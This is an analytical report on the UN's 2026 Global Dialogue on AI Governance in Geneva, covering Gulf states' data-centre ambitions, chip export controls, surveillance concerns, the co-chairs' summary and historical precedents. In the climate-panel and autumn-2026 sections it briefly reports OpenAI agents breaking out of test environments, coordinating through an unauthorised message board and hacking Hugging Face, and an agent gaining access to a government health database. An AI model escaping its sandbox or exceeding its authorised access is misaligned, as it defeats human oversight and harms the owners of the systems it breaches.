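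Al Mannai named three Qatari aims: wider access to compute and open models, including in Arabic; safe models under compatible national rules; and respect for human rights. He then announced the ethics alliance, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Qatar Launches Global Alliance for AI Ethics at UN AI Governance Dialogue* reports. The alliance is an initiative of Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha, according to QNA's *Qatar Announces Launch of the Global Alliance for AI Ethics*.

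Qatar Foundation, the university's parent body, describes the alliance as a "Global South gateway" in *Global Alliance for AI Ethics hosted by QF’s HBKU launches in Geneva* (2026). The UN's technology office supported the alliance's first roundtable. A university can bring researchers together without waiting for governments to agree, but it cannot commit any government to follow their recommendations.

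Bahrain made the most ambitious proposal. Its minister said Bahrain was working with the DCO on "exploratory work for initiating a study for a global AI treaty initiative", according to the United Nations transcript. Before negotiations could begin, governments would have to complete the study, agree that they wanted a treaty and find a forum other than the Dialogue to write one. The minister also wanted any approach to respect "national policy priorities", which could leave a treaty with few firm duties.

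Oman described its data-centre plans in the session on AI divides. Its official accounts are more general. The Foreign Ministry's *Geneva* (2026) reports that the country contributed to discussions and workshops, and Oman Observer's *Don't let AI shape humanity's future* (2026) mentions its work with the UN on safe and responsible AI.

There is almost no public record of Kuwait's role in Geneva. Three months later, the country expressed support for the Dialogue and the Panel at the General Assembly, the Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Anba (2026) reported.

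The Gulf states had little formal control over the meeting. None of the eight co-leads of the thematic sessions came from the region, and the Panel named no Gulf government among the donors.

### Large data centres that depend on American chips

The Gulf states matter to the debate on AI because they can pay for data centres that most members of the Group of 77 cannot afford. They also have plenty of gas, sunshine and land. Cooling is harder in the desert heat, but a company that has waited years for a grid connection in Europe or the United States may accept that.

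| State | Main project | Planned size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | AI campus in Abu Dhabi, built by the Emirati company G42 | 5 gigawatts | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Data centres of the state-owned company Humain | About 6 gigawatts by 2034 | First two sites, of up to 100 megawatts each, due in early 2026 |
| Qatar | Joint venture between the state-owned company Qai and the investor Brookfield | $20 billion, partly abroad | Announced in December 2025 |
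| Kuwait | Microsoft cloud region for AI | No gigawatt-scale plan | Announced in March 2025 |
| Bahrain | Amazon Web Services cloud region | No gigawatt-scale plan | Open since 2019 |
| Oman | National data-centre plans | Several gigawatts | Planned |

Most of this capacity is still only planned. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, under the name Stargate UAE. The 6 gigawatts Alswaha mentioned in Geneva was probably Humain's target for 2034, although he spoke of reaching it "over the next few years".

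The US government largely decides how quickly these sites can get their chips, because the sites are designed for Nvidia chips and exporters need a licence to send the best ones to the Gulf. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. American officials mainly worry that Chinese companies could obtain the chips or use them remotely.

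That is a large order, but small beside the plans. Even at a generous 4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the power needed would be:

35,000 chips × 4 kilowatts = 140 megawatts

That would not fill the first 200-megawatt phase in Abu Dhabi, and is less than 3% of the full campus. American companies that operate in the Gulf can get separate licences, so the total supply is larger. G42 and Humain would still need many more approvals to complete what they have announced.

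As a condition of its May 2025 agreement with the United States, the UAE also promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. Much of the Emirati money for AI infrastructure will therefore go to the United States, which already has more of that infrastructure than any other country.

The United States has since relaxed its chip curbs on the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. This shows how much chip supply depends on wider relations with Washington, and a later president could tighten the rules again.

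The war also exposed a physical risk to data centres in the Gulf. In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the company. Bahrain's minister did not mention the drone attacks in Geneva when he said his government had moved about 85% of its computing work to the cloud. In September, a senior Kuwaiti diplomat called for more cooperation to protect vital civilian digital infrastructure, Al-Anba reported.

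The Gulf states have not all made the same choice between the United States and China on AI. Qatar and the UAE joined the American-led Pax Silica in January 2026. Ten days after the Dialogue opened, Oman became a founding member of China's new AI organisation, according to the Omani Foreign Ministry's *Oman joins Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026). Al Shidhani, who had led Oman's delegation in Geneva, signed the agreement in Shanghai.

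### Years of work at the UN

The UAE appointed Al Olama as the world's first AI minister in 2017. He later served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel and the Dialogue. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a member of Saudi Arabia's advisory assembly, also served on that body and returned to Geneva with the Saudi delegation. An Emirati now sits on the Panel, though as an individual rather than a government representative.

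In July 2025, the head of the Emirati telecoms regulator, Majed Al Mesmar, co-chaired the ITU's separate AI Governance Dialogue with France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot. Their closing statement gave the UAE a say in which subjects the meeting emphasised. The UAE had no such role at the UN's Dialogue a year later.

Saudi Arabia has mostly built institutions and hosted meetings. It helped found the Digital Cooperation Organization in 2020 and hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh in December 2024. Human rights groups criticised the choice of host because Saudi courts had jailed people for what they wrote online.

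### A bridge, or another centre of power?

One argument for calling the Gulf states a bridge is that they fund AI projects abroad. In November 2025, the UAE pledged $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, a third of what Guterres wants for the Global Fund. The year before, Microsoft and G42 had announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. Gulf institutions have also released open models that universities anywhere can download and adapt, including Falcon from Abu Dhabi.

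Gulf governments can also talk to both the United States and China, since they buy American chips and trade heavily with China. Their ministers know technology chief executives whom most African ministers never meet. Alswaha's ministry has publicised his meetings in Seattle with the heads of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. If he told such executives what poorer countries need, small states could gain some influence they lack on their own.

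The first argument against this concerns where the computing capacity will be. Alswaha said the world would need more than 80 gigawatts of AI capacity and that Saudi Arabia aimed for 6. That would be about 7.5% of the total in a country with 0.4% of the world's people. He did not explain the 80-gigawatt figure, so the share is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Saudi Arabia wants to join the countries at the top of the list he criticised.

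AI use is just as uneven. Al Olama said that 70% of people in the UAE use AI, more than twice the average that Microsoft's Brad Smith gave for the Global North. The UAE's rate of use is very different from that of the countries it offers to help.

Investment abroad can put data centres in more countries without giving those countries control over them. A Kenyan company that rents computing power from a data centre owned by the Emirati firm G42 depends on G42 for the service and on the US government for access to the chips. When the United States restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, a Gulf data-centre owner could not have restored its customers' access.

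The evidence for the second reading is stronger, because the Gulf states' projects at home are much larger and more specific than their promises abroad. But a poorer country could still gain from a new supplier, because three or four competing sellers of compute are better for a buyer than two, especially if one lends on easy terms. The Gulf states could do more to act as a bridge by reserving a fixed share of their capacity, at cost, for universities in poorer countries. Even 1% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus would be 50 megawatts, enough for more than 12,000 chips by the same generous estimate.

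### Surveillance and the governments' answers

None of the four Gulf ministers mentioned surveillance in the plenary. Al Mannai came closest when he said the use of AI must respect international law. On the same day, Switzerland spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that no Gulf state has joined, and warned of the abuse of AI for arbitrary surveillance.

AI makes surveillance cheaper. Police once needed officers to watch cameras and read messages, but software can now match faces across thousands of cameras or search millions of posts for criticism of a ruler. Dubai's police have run a face-recognition programme, Oyoon, since 2018, and they credited it with more than 300 arrests in its first year. Human rights groups fear that the authorities could use the same tools against dissidents, because the UAE has imprisoned critics such as the activist Ahmed Mansoor.

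In 2019, the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track its users' conversations and movements. The Associated Press linked the app to G42, the company now building the Abu Dhabi campus. One of ToTok's founders denied the spying. The telecoms regulator replied that Emirati law prohibits unlawful interception, but the same laws can permit interception that the government orders.

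A Saudi court sentenced a retired teacher, Mohammed al-Ghamdi, to death in 2023 over social media posts and videos. An appeal court overturned the sentence, and he later received 30 years in prison. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News he was ashamed of the case but could not tell a judge to ignore the law. Critics reply that the royal family makes the law.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Stresses Human Responsibility in AI Use* (2026) reports that the kingdom has since said that people must remain responsible for the use of AI, and that users should know what a system can do and where it may fail. These principles are sensible for a hospital, but they would not protect someone like al-Ghamdi, because a system can be accurate, well documented and under human control and still be used to search for critics.

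The American export conditions do little about surveillance. They are meant to keep chips away from China, and the November 2025 announcement did not mention it. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty protecting privacy and free expression.

This affects foreign customers too. An African health ministry that rents compute in the Gulf can encrypt its stored records and keep the keys at home. But an AI system normally has to decrypt the records to work on them, so the ministry would still have to trust the company that runs the machines and the government that regulates it.

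## What did the Dialogue produce, and can it change anything?

The Dialogue produced an 18-page summary, a larger directory of UN projects, a voluntary list of partnerships and an idea for linking existing work on AI governance. None of these obliges a government or company to do anything. Past forums with as little power have influenced later decisions, but usually because governments had given another body the job of making rules. No global body has that job for AI.

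### The Co-Chairs' Summary

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar published the Co-Chairs' Summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the session, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN Innovation Network lists the four areas in which they observed "emerging convergence":

| Subject | What the co-chairs observed | What the wording leaves open |
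|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | AI can help development if people weigh its benefits against its risks and countries build capacity as well as access | Which risks outweigh the benefits |
| AI divides | Gaps in compute, data, skills and institutions affect which countries benefit, so sustained investment is essential | Who should pay, and how much |
| Human rights | People must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life | Whether anyone has a legal duty to do more than consider them |
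| Cooperation | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together | Which body should do what |

The four areas of convergence roughly follow the four thematic sessions, but safety is almost absent. Only the part about compatible rules remains from the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The co-chairs did not include frontier models, safety tests or the loss of human control, although most non-governmental groups had put safety first in the consultations. Delegates may simply have disagreed on these subjects, since the co-chairs listed only points on which they thought delegates were moving closer. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs also acknowledged different views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI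 governance".

CADE notes that the co-chairs gave prominence to developing countries' main argument, that access to AI is of limited use to a country that cannot shape or govern it. Bangladesh and other developing countries had also asked for the Global Fund to start work, but the passage on AI divides calls for investment without naming a fund.

Five civil society coalitions had asked for much more than a promise to "consider" human rights. According to the Global Network Initiative, they wanted the co-chairs to affirm that international human rights law already applies to AI and to call for bans or moratoria on the most dangerous uses. They also wanted a "precautionary approach", which generally means acting against a serious risk before the evidence is complete.

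Even that wording may overstate how much governments agree. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compared the written statements and found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China. Uruguay delivered that statement, but its own national statement refers explicitly to human rights law. The contrast suggests that the bloc either could not agree on human rights language or did not consider it a priority, although a government can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it.

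Protecting children has broader support. De Mooij, who wrote both articles for the Center on International Cooperation, singles it out among the Summary's recurring themes. G7 leaders had also called for coordinated action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments that disagree about frontier models could probably agree on protecting children.

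According to the Global Network Initiative, the co-chairs told participants in Geneva that the work before the 2027 session would include building institutions to follow up, involving regions more deeply and increasing countries' capacity. Their successors do not have to follow these suggestions.

### The Dialogue of Dialogues and the two hubs

The last working session was called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", and the United Nations describes it as a "closing synthesis". Chatham House uses the same name for a broader idea, in which the UN would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator.

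Under this approach, a small group of governments, researchers, companies and campaigners would work on one problem, such as how to watermark AI-generated images so that software can recognise them. If five countries agreed on a test for watermarks, a developer in Nairobi could pass it once and sell in all five. Other countries could adopt the test later. The UN would tell each group what the others were doing and help make their results compatible. Chatham House calls these results "translation keys" between different countries' rules.

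It also warns that the approach could increase fragmentation if governments handle it badly. Three groups might each write a watermark standard, for example, and leave developers with more tests than before. Someone would need to notice the overlap early and persuade the groups to merge their work. In August, Chatham House was still recommending that the UN's technology office take on this coordination, so no organization yet had an established role in it.

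Chatham House likens the idea to the IPCC, the UN's aviation agency and the World Health Organization. The last two are poor comparisons because they have founding treaties, permanent staff and budgets, and can adopt rules that apply to their members unless a government opts out.

The UN also has trouble coordinating its own work. Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, told the final plenary that the organisation had to make its many AI activities coherent. Earlier that afternoon, a UNESCO official had said that only 87 of 623 projects to build countries' AI capacity, or 14%, involved more than one UN body, according to the UN transcript.

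The UN AI Resource Hub is meant to help with this, and it already works as a directory. The UN first presented it in December 2025, and the version launched in Geneva has more than 1,000 entries and a new page on training, fellowships and contacts. But the hub can only list what UN bodies offer, and they offer much less training than other kinds of help. The UNESCO official counted 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but only 152 entries for training.

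The AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary list of existing projects, is harder to judge. Chatham House describes it as a way for like-minded groups to share knowledge and work together, but gives no example of a partnership that began there. A project that found a donor or technical partner through the hub, and could not have gone ahead otherwise, would be better evidence of the hub's effect than a longer list.

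### Did Geneva meet expectations?

Some expectations for the Dialogue were unrealistic. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, wrote that developing countries would take part "with full standing to shape outcomes". They spoke on equal terms, but the only formal outcome was a text by two ambassadors.

Camelli and de Mooij had set out a more detailed plan in January 2026. They wanted governments to develop a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework with six documents attached. They expected this to take two sessions, so it would be unfair to treat every missing document as a failure of the first session.

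| Proposed document | What Geneva contributed |
|---|---|
| Framework for testing frontier models | Guterres's call for common baselines |
| Declaration on AI and reliable information | No draft; civil society groups later asked for a working group |
| Framework for access to compute, data and skills | A network of training centres, but no fund |
| Guidelines for governments' own use of AI | Examples from individual countries, such as the Dutch register of algorithms |
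| Mechanism for making national rules compatible | Costa Rica's proposal for "minimum viable interoperability" |
| Paper on how international bodies could coordinate | The Dialogue of Dialogues session |

The Dialogue therefore produced ideas for most of the documents but no drafts. The testing framework is furthest from completion because it faces the same obstacles as Guterres's baselines.

Camelli and de Mooij also warned against two days of scripted national statements and recommended regional consultations, written submissions and online participation. The organisers followed these recommendations well but only partly avoided scripted statements, which filled the governments' plenary and much of the thematic sessions.

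The plan also required governments to negotiate the Roadmap, even though the Dialogue is not designed for negotiation. They could start only during their 2027 consultations, which will probably be too short for six documents.

By September, de Mooij was judging the first session by a lower standard than the January paper had set. He wrote that it had put a universal process in place, tested the format and found some broad agreement, and that the second would have to go further, which is a fair assessment.

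### Setting the agenda: the Internet Governance Forum

A forum without power can still get governments to take up a subject they would otherwise ignore. The Internet Governance Forum, which has no more power than the Dialogue, has tried to do this every year since 2006.

The General Assembly made the Forum permanent in December 2025, and the Forum has inspired many national and regional versions. But the main decisions on the subjects it discussed came from elsewhere. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States in 2013, Brazil called a separate conference in São Paulo to agree on principles for the internet. In 2016, ten years after the Forum's first meeting, the United States gave up its special oversight of the internet's address system, following negotiations led by the organisation that manages the system. Participants in the Forum had argued about that oversight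 for years and may have helped create pressure for the change.

Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative said on the Dialogue's final afternoon that AI governance could draw on this experience. He recommended an inclusive process, clear priorities and human rights law as a common standard. The five civil society coalitions have since urged the Dialogue's next co-chairs to attend the Forum's 2026 meeting, which falls between the two Dialogues.

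The comparison is limited because internet companies need to cooperate in a way that AI developers do not. Networks can exchange data only if they use the same technical standards, so even rivals have a reason to agree. A company can train a frontier model without the agreement of its competitors or any foreign government, so discussion alone is less likely to change how AI companies behave.

### Sharing the evidence: the climate panel

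The Dialogue can also give every government the same account of the evidence. This would help most in countries with few experts of their own, which may otherwise have to rely on what a supplier tells them.

The IPCC is the best-known precedent. It published its first report in 1990, and the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty that December. Countries began signing the treaty in June 1992. The IPCC's later reports informed the Paris Agreement of 2015. Shared evidence helped governments reach agreements quickly, but it did not make them cut emissions fast enough, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

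The Panel has already shown that it can work faster than the IPCC. In July 2026, autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About two months later, as the General Assembly opened in September, the Panel's independent scientists described the incident in a short brief, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

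The main difference from climate change is that the Assembly asked negotiators to write a treaty after the first climate report, but has given nobody that task for AI. Evidence about AI is also harder to collect. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without permission from an oil company, but they often need an AI company's help to examine its models. At a Brookings forum on 23 July, participants complained that outsiders have limited knowledge of how the leading laboratories manage risks internally. They suggested deciding which information companies should publish and which they should share only with evaluators.

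### Agreeing on terms and incident reports: the OECD

Common definitions are a more modest goal, but the Dialogue has a better chance of achieving it. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, defined "AI system" in its non-binding principles of 2019 and revised the definition in 2023. The European Union then used a very similar definition in its AI Act, which is legally binding on companies.

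Incident reports could develop in the same way. At the Brookings forum, participants discussed a Californian law on reporting AI incidents that covers four categories of risk. California and New York have coordinated their definitions, and the G7 is encouraging others to use the OECD's system for classifying incidents. Participants warned that different methods could make reports from different places impossible to compare. For instance, if one country counts only accidents that injure people and another also counts near misses, the second will appear to have more dangerous AI even if it just keeps more careful records.

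The Dialogue could bring this work to countries outside the OECD and let them propose changes. A Kenyan regulator might want a category for dangerous mistranslations, which a Californian lawmaker is less likely to consider. Chatham House thinks Costa Rica's plan is achievable because its first steps are technical rather than openly political. That is mostly right, although governments may argue about whether a faulty welfare decision counts as an "incident".

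The OECD had advantages that the Dialogue lacks, including permanent staff and a small membership with fairly similar economies. The easiest solution would be to start from the OECD's work. Some governments may resist definitions they did not help write, so the co-chairs would need to invite real changes to them instead of asking for approval.

Finlay (2026) wrote in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks is "already in our hands". This is plausible for documentation and incident reports, because many of the methods exist and governments mainly need to adopt them. It is too optimistic for highly autonomous systems, because the Panel found that developers cannot yet control them reliably.

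### Preparing a later agreement: the nuclear agency

A discussion can also prepare the way for a stronger institution. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. In 1953, the United States and the Soviet Union held most of the world's nuclear technology and did not want outsiders to inspect it. By 1957 the agency was operating, because both countries had concluded that it was safer if each could see some of what the other was doing. By analogy, American and Chinese opposition to inspections of AI laboratories may not last.

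The history of nuclear inspections is encouraging about how quickly rivals can change their minds, but less so about what they may accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections were limited, and it gained much broader access only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty's full inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States and the Soviet Union never had to open their weapons programmes in the same way. An AI agency built on that model could inspect almost every country except the two with the most powerful systems.

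AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can count and seal in a storage room, because someone can copy a model onto another computer in hours. Large data centres are easier to find, so inspectors might begin with those. The Dialogue could at most help governments discuss an AI inspection agency. To create one, they would need a separate negotiation, with American and Chinese support.

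### What outside experts thought

Participants in the Brookings forum, who spoke anonymously, were cautiously positive. Several thought the Panel's report had helped the UN move beyond capacity-building into safety and security. More than one saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and saw no clear way forward.

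One speaker compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra, in that it would coordinate existing institutions instead of writing new frameworks. Unlike musicians in an orchestra, the United States has not agreed to follow the UN's lead or to work from a common plan. Participants thought any international forum would make more progress if the United States took part.

Chatham House is more hopeful about what other countries can do on their own. It thinks they can make their rules compatible without binding the United States or China, so that they do not have to choose between the American, Chinese and European systems. It suggests Britain could bring some of these countries together, because Britain has strong safety researchers and is in contact with both Washington and Beijing.

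This is a good reason to continue, but it applies more to ordinary products than to frontier models. If Britain, Kenya and Brazil agree on how to test medical chatbots, companies that want to sell there will probably comply. The same agreement would have less effect on an American lab training a new model for its own use.

The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! think access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments, because it recurred in the statements and fits the UN's work on development. Governments do agree more on access than on human rights, but widening access costs money, and rich countries offered no new fund in Geneva.

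Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) predicted that the Dialogue and the Panel would struggle with a lack of funding, US-China rivalry and the absence of any means of enforcement, and all three problems remain.

### AI at the UN in autumn 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier. The Dialogue can explain little of this increase, because AI had advanced enormously in the meantime and people still had the recent Hugging Face incident in mind. Participants in the Brookings forum had doubted that the autumn session would produce much substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. Around the same time, the two countries agreed on their own channel for AI incidents.

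On 23 September, France's foreign minister chaired a Security Council meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to acquire knowledge usable in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. That day, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

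Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His statement is compatible with talks, including the Dialogue, as long as they do not lead to rules.

Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can impose binding obligations. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and 178 of the UN's 193 members have no seat on it. If governments move their discussions of frontier models there, most countries will lose the equal voice they had in Geneva.

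### What will decide the Dialogue's future

On 16 October, the President of the General Assembly appointed the next co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, the United Nations announced. That gave them 199 days before the New York session opens on 3 May 2027, seven weeks less than López and Tammsaar had. Their job is also harder, because they must help governments agree on "common understandings" in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

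If governments begin those consultations only after the session, they will have about four months. That is enough time for a short text on child protection, basic definitions and a common incident form, especially if officials prepare drafts over the winter, but probably not enough to settle what counts as a dangerous model. Switzerland will also host an AI summit in Geneva in 2027, which will take up the same officials' time but could give willing countries a place to sign a firmer agreement.

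António Guterres steps down as UN Secretary-General at the end of 2026, after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical moment for global AI governance. Chatham House points out that his successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it less priority. This is a serious risk because the Dialogue has no budget of its own, so a new Secretary-General could weaken it simply by assigning its staff to other work.

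The Assembly has scheduled only one more session of the Dialogue, but the Panel's members have three-year terms, so the Panel could still be writing annual reports in 2028 with no Dialogue at which to present them. The negotiators probably expected the Dialogue to continue. In the text reproduced by the ITU, they wrote that it would "initially" meet in 2026 and 2027.

The United States would struggle to end the Dialogue alone, because the Assembly can renew it by a vote, just as the Assembly appointed the Panel over American opposition. A majority vote cannot create a common understanding, however. If the United States or China rejects the text in 2027, the other governments can keep the Dialogue going, but they will still need separate agreements with the countries where companies build most frontier models.
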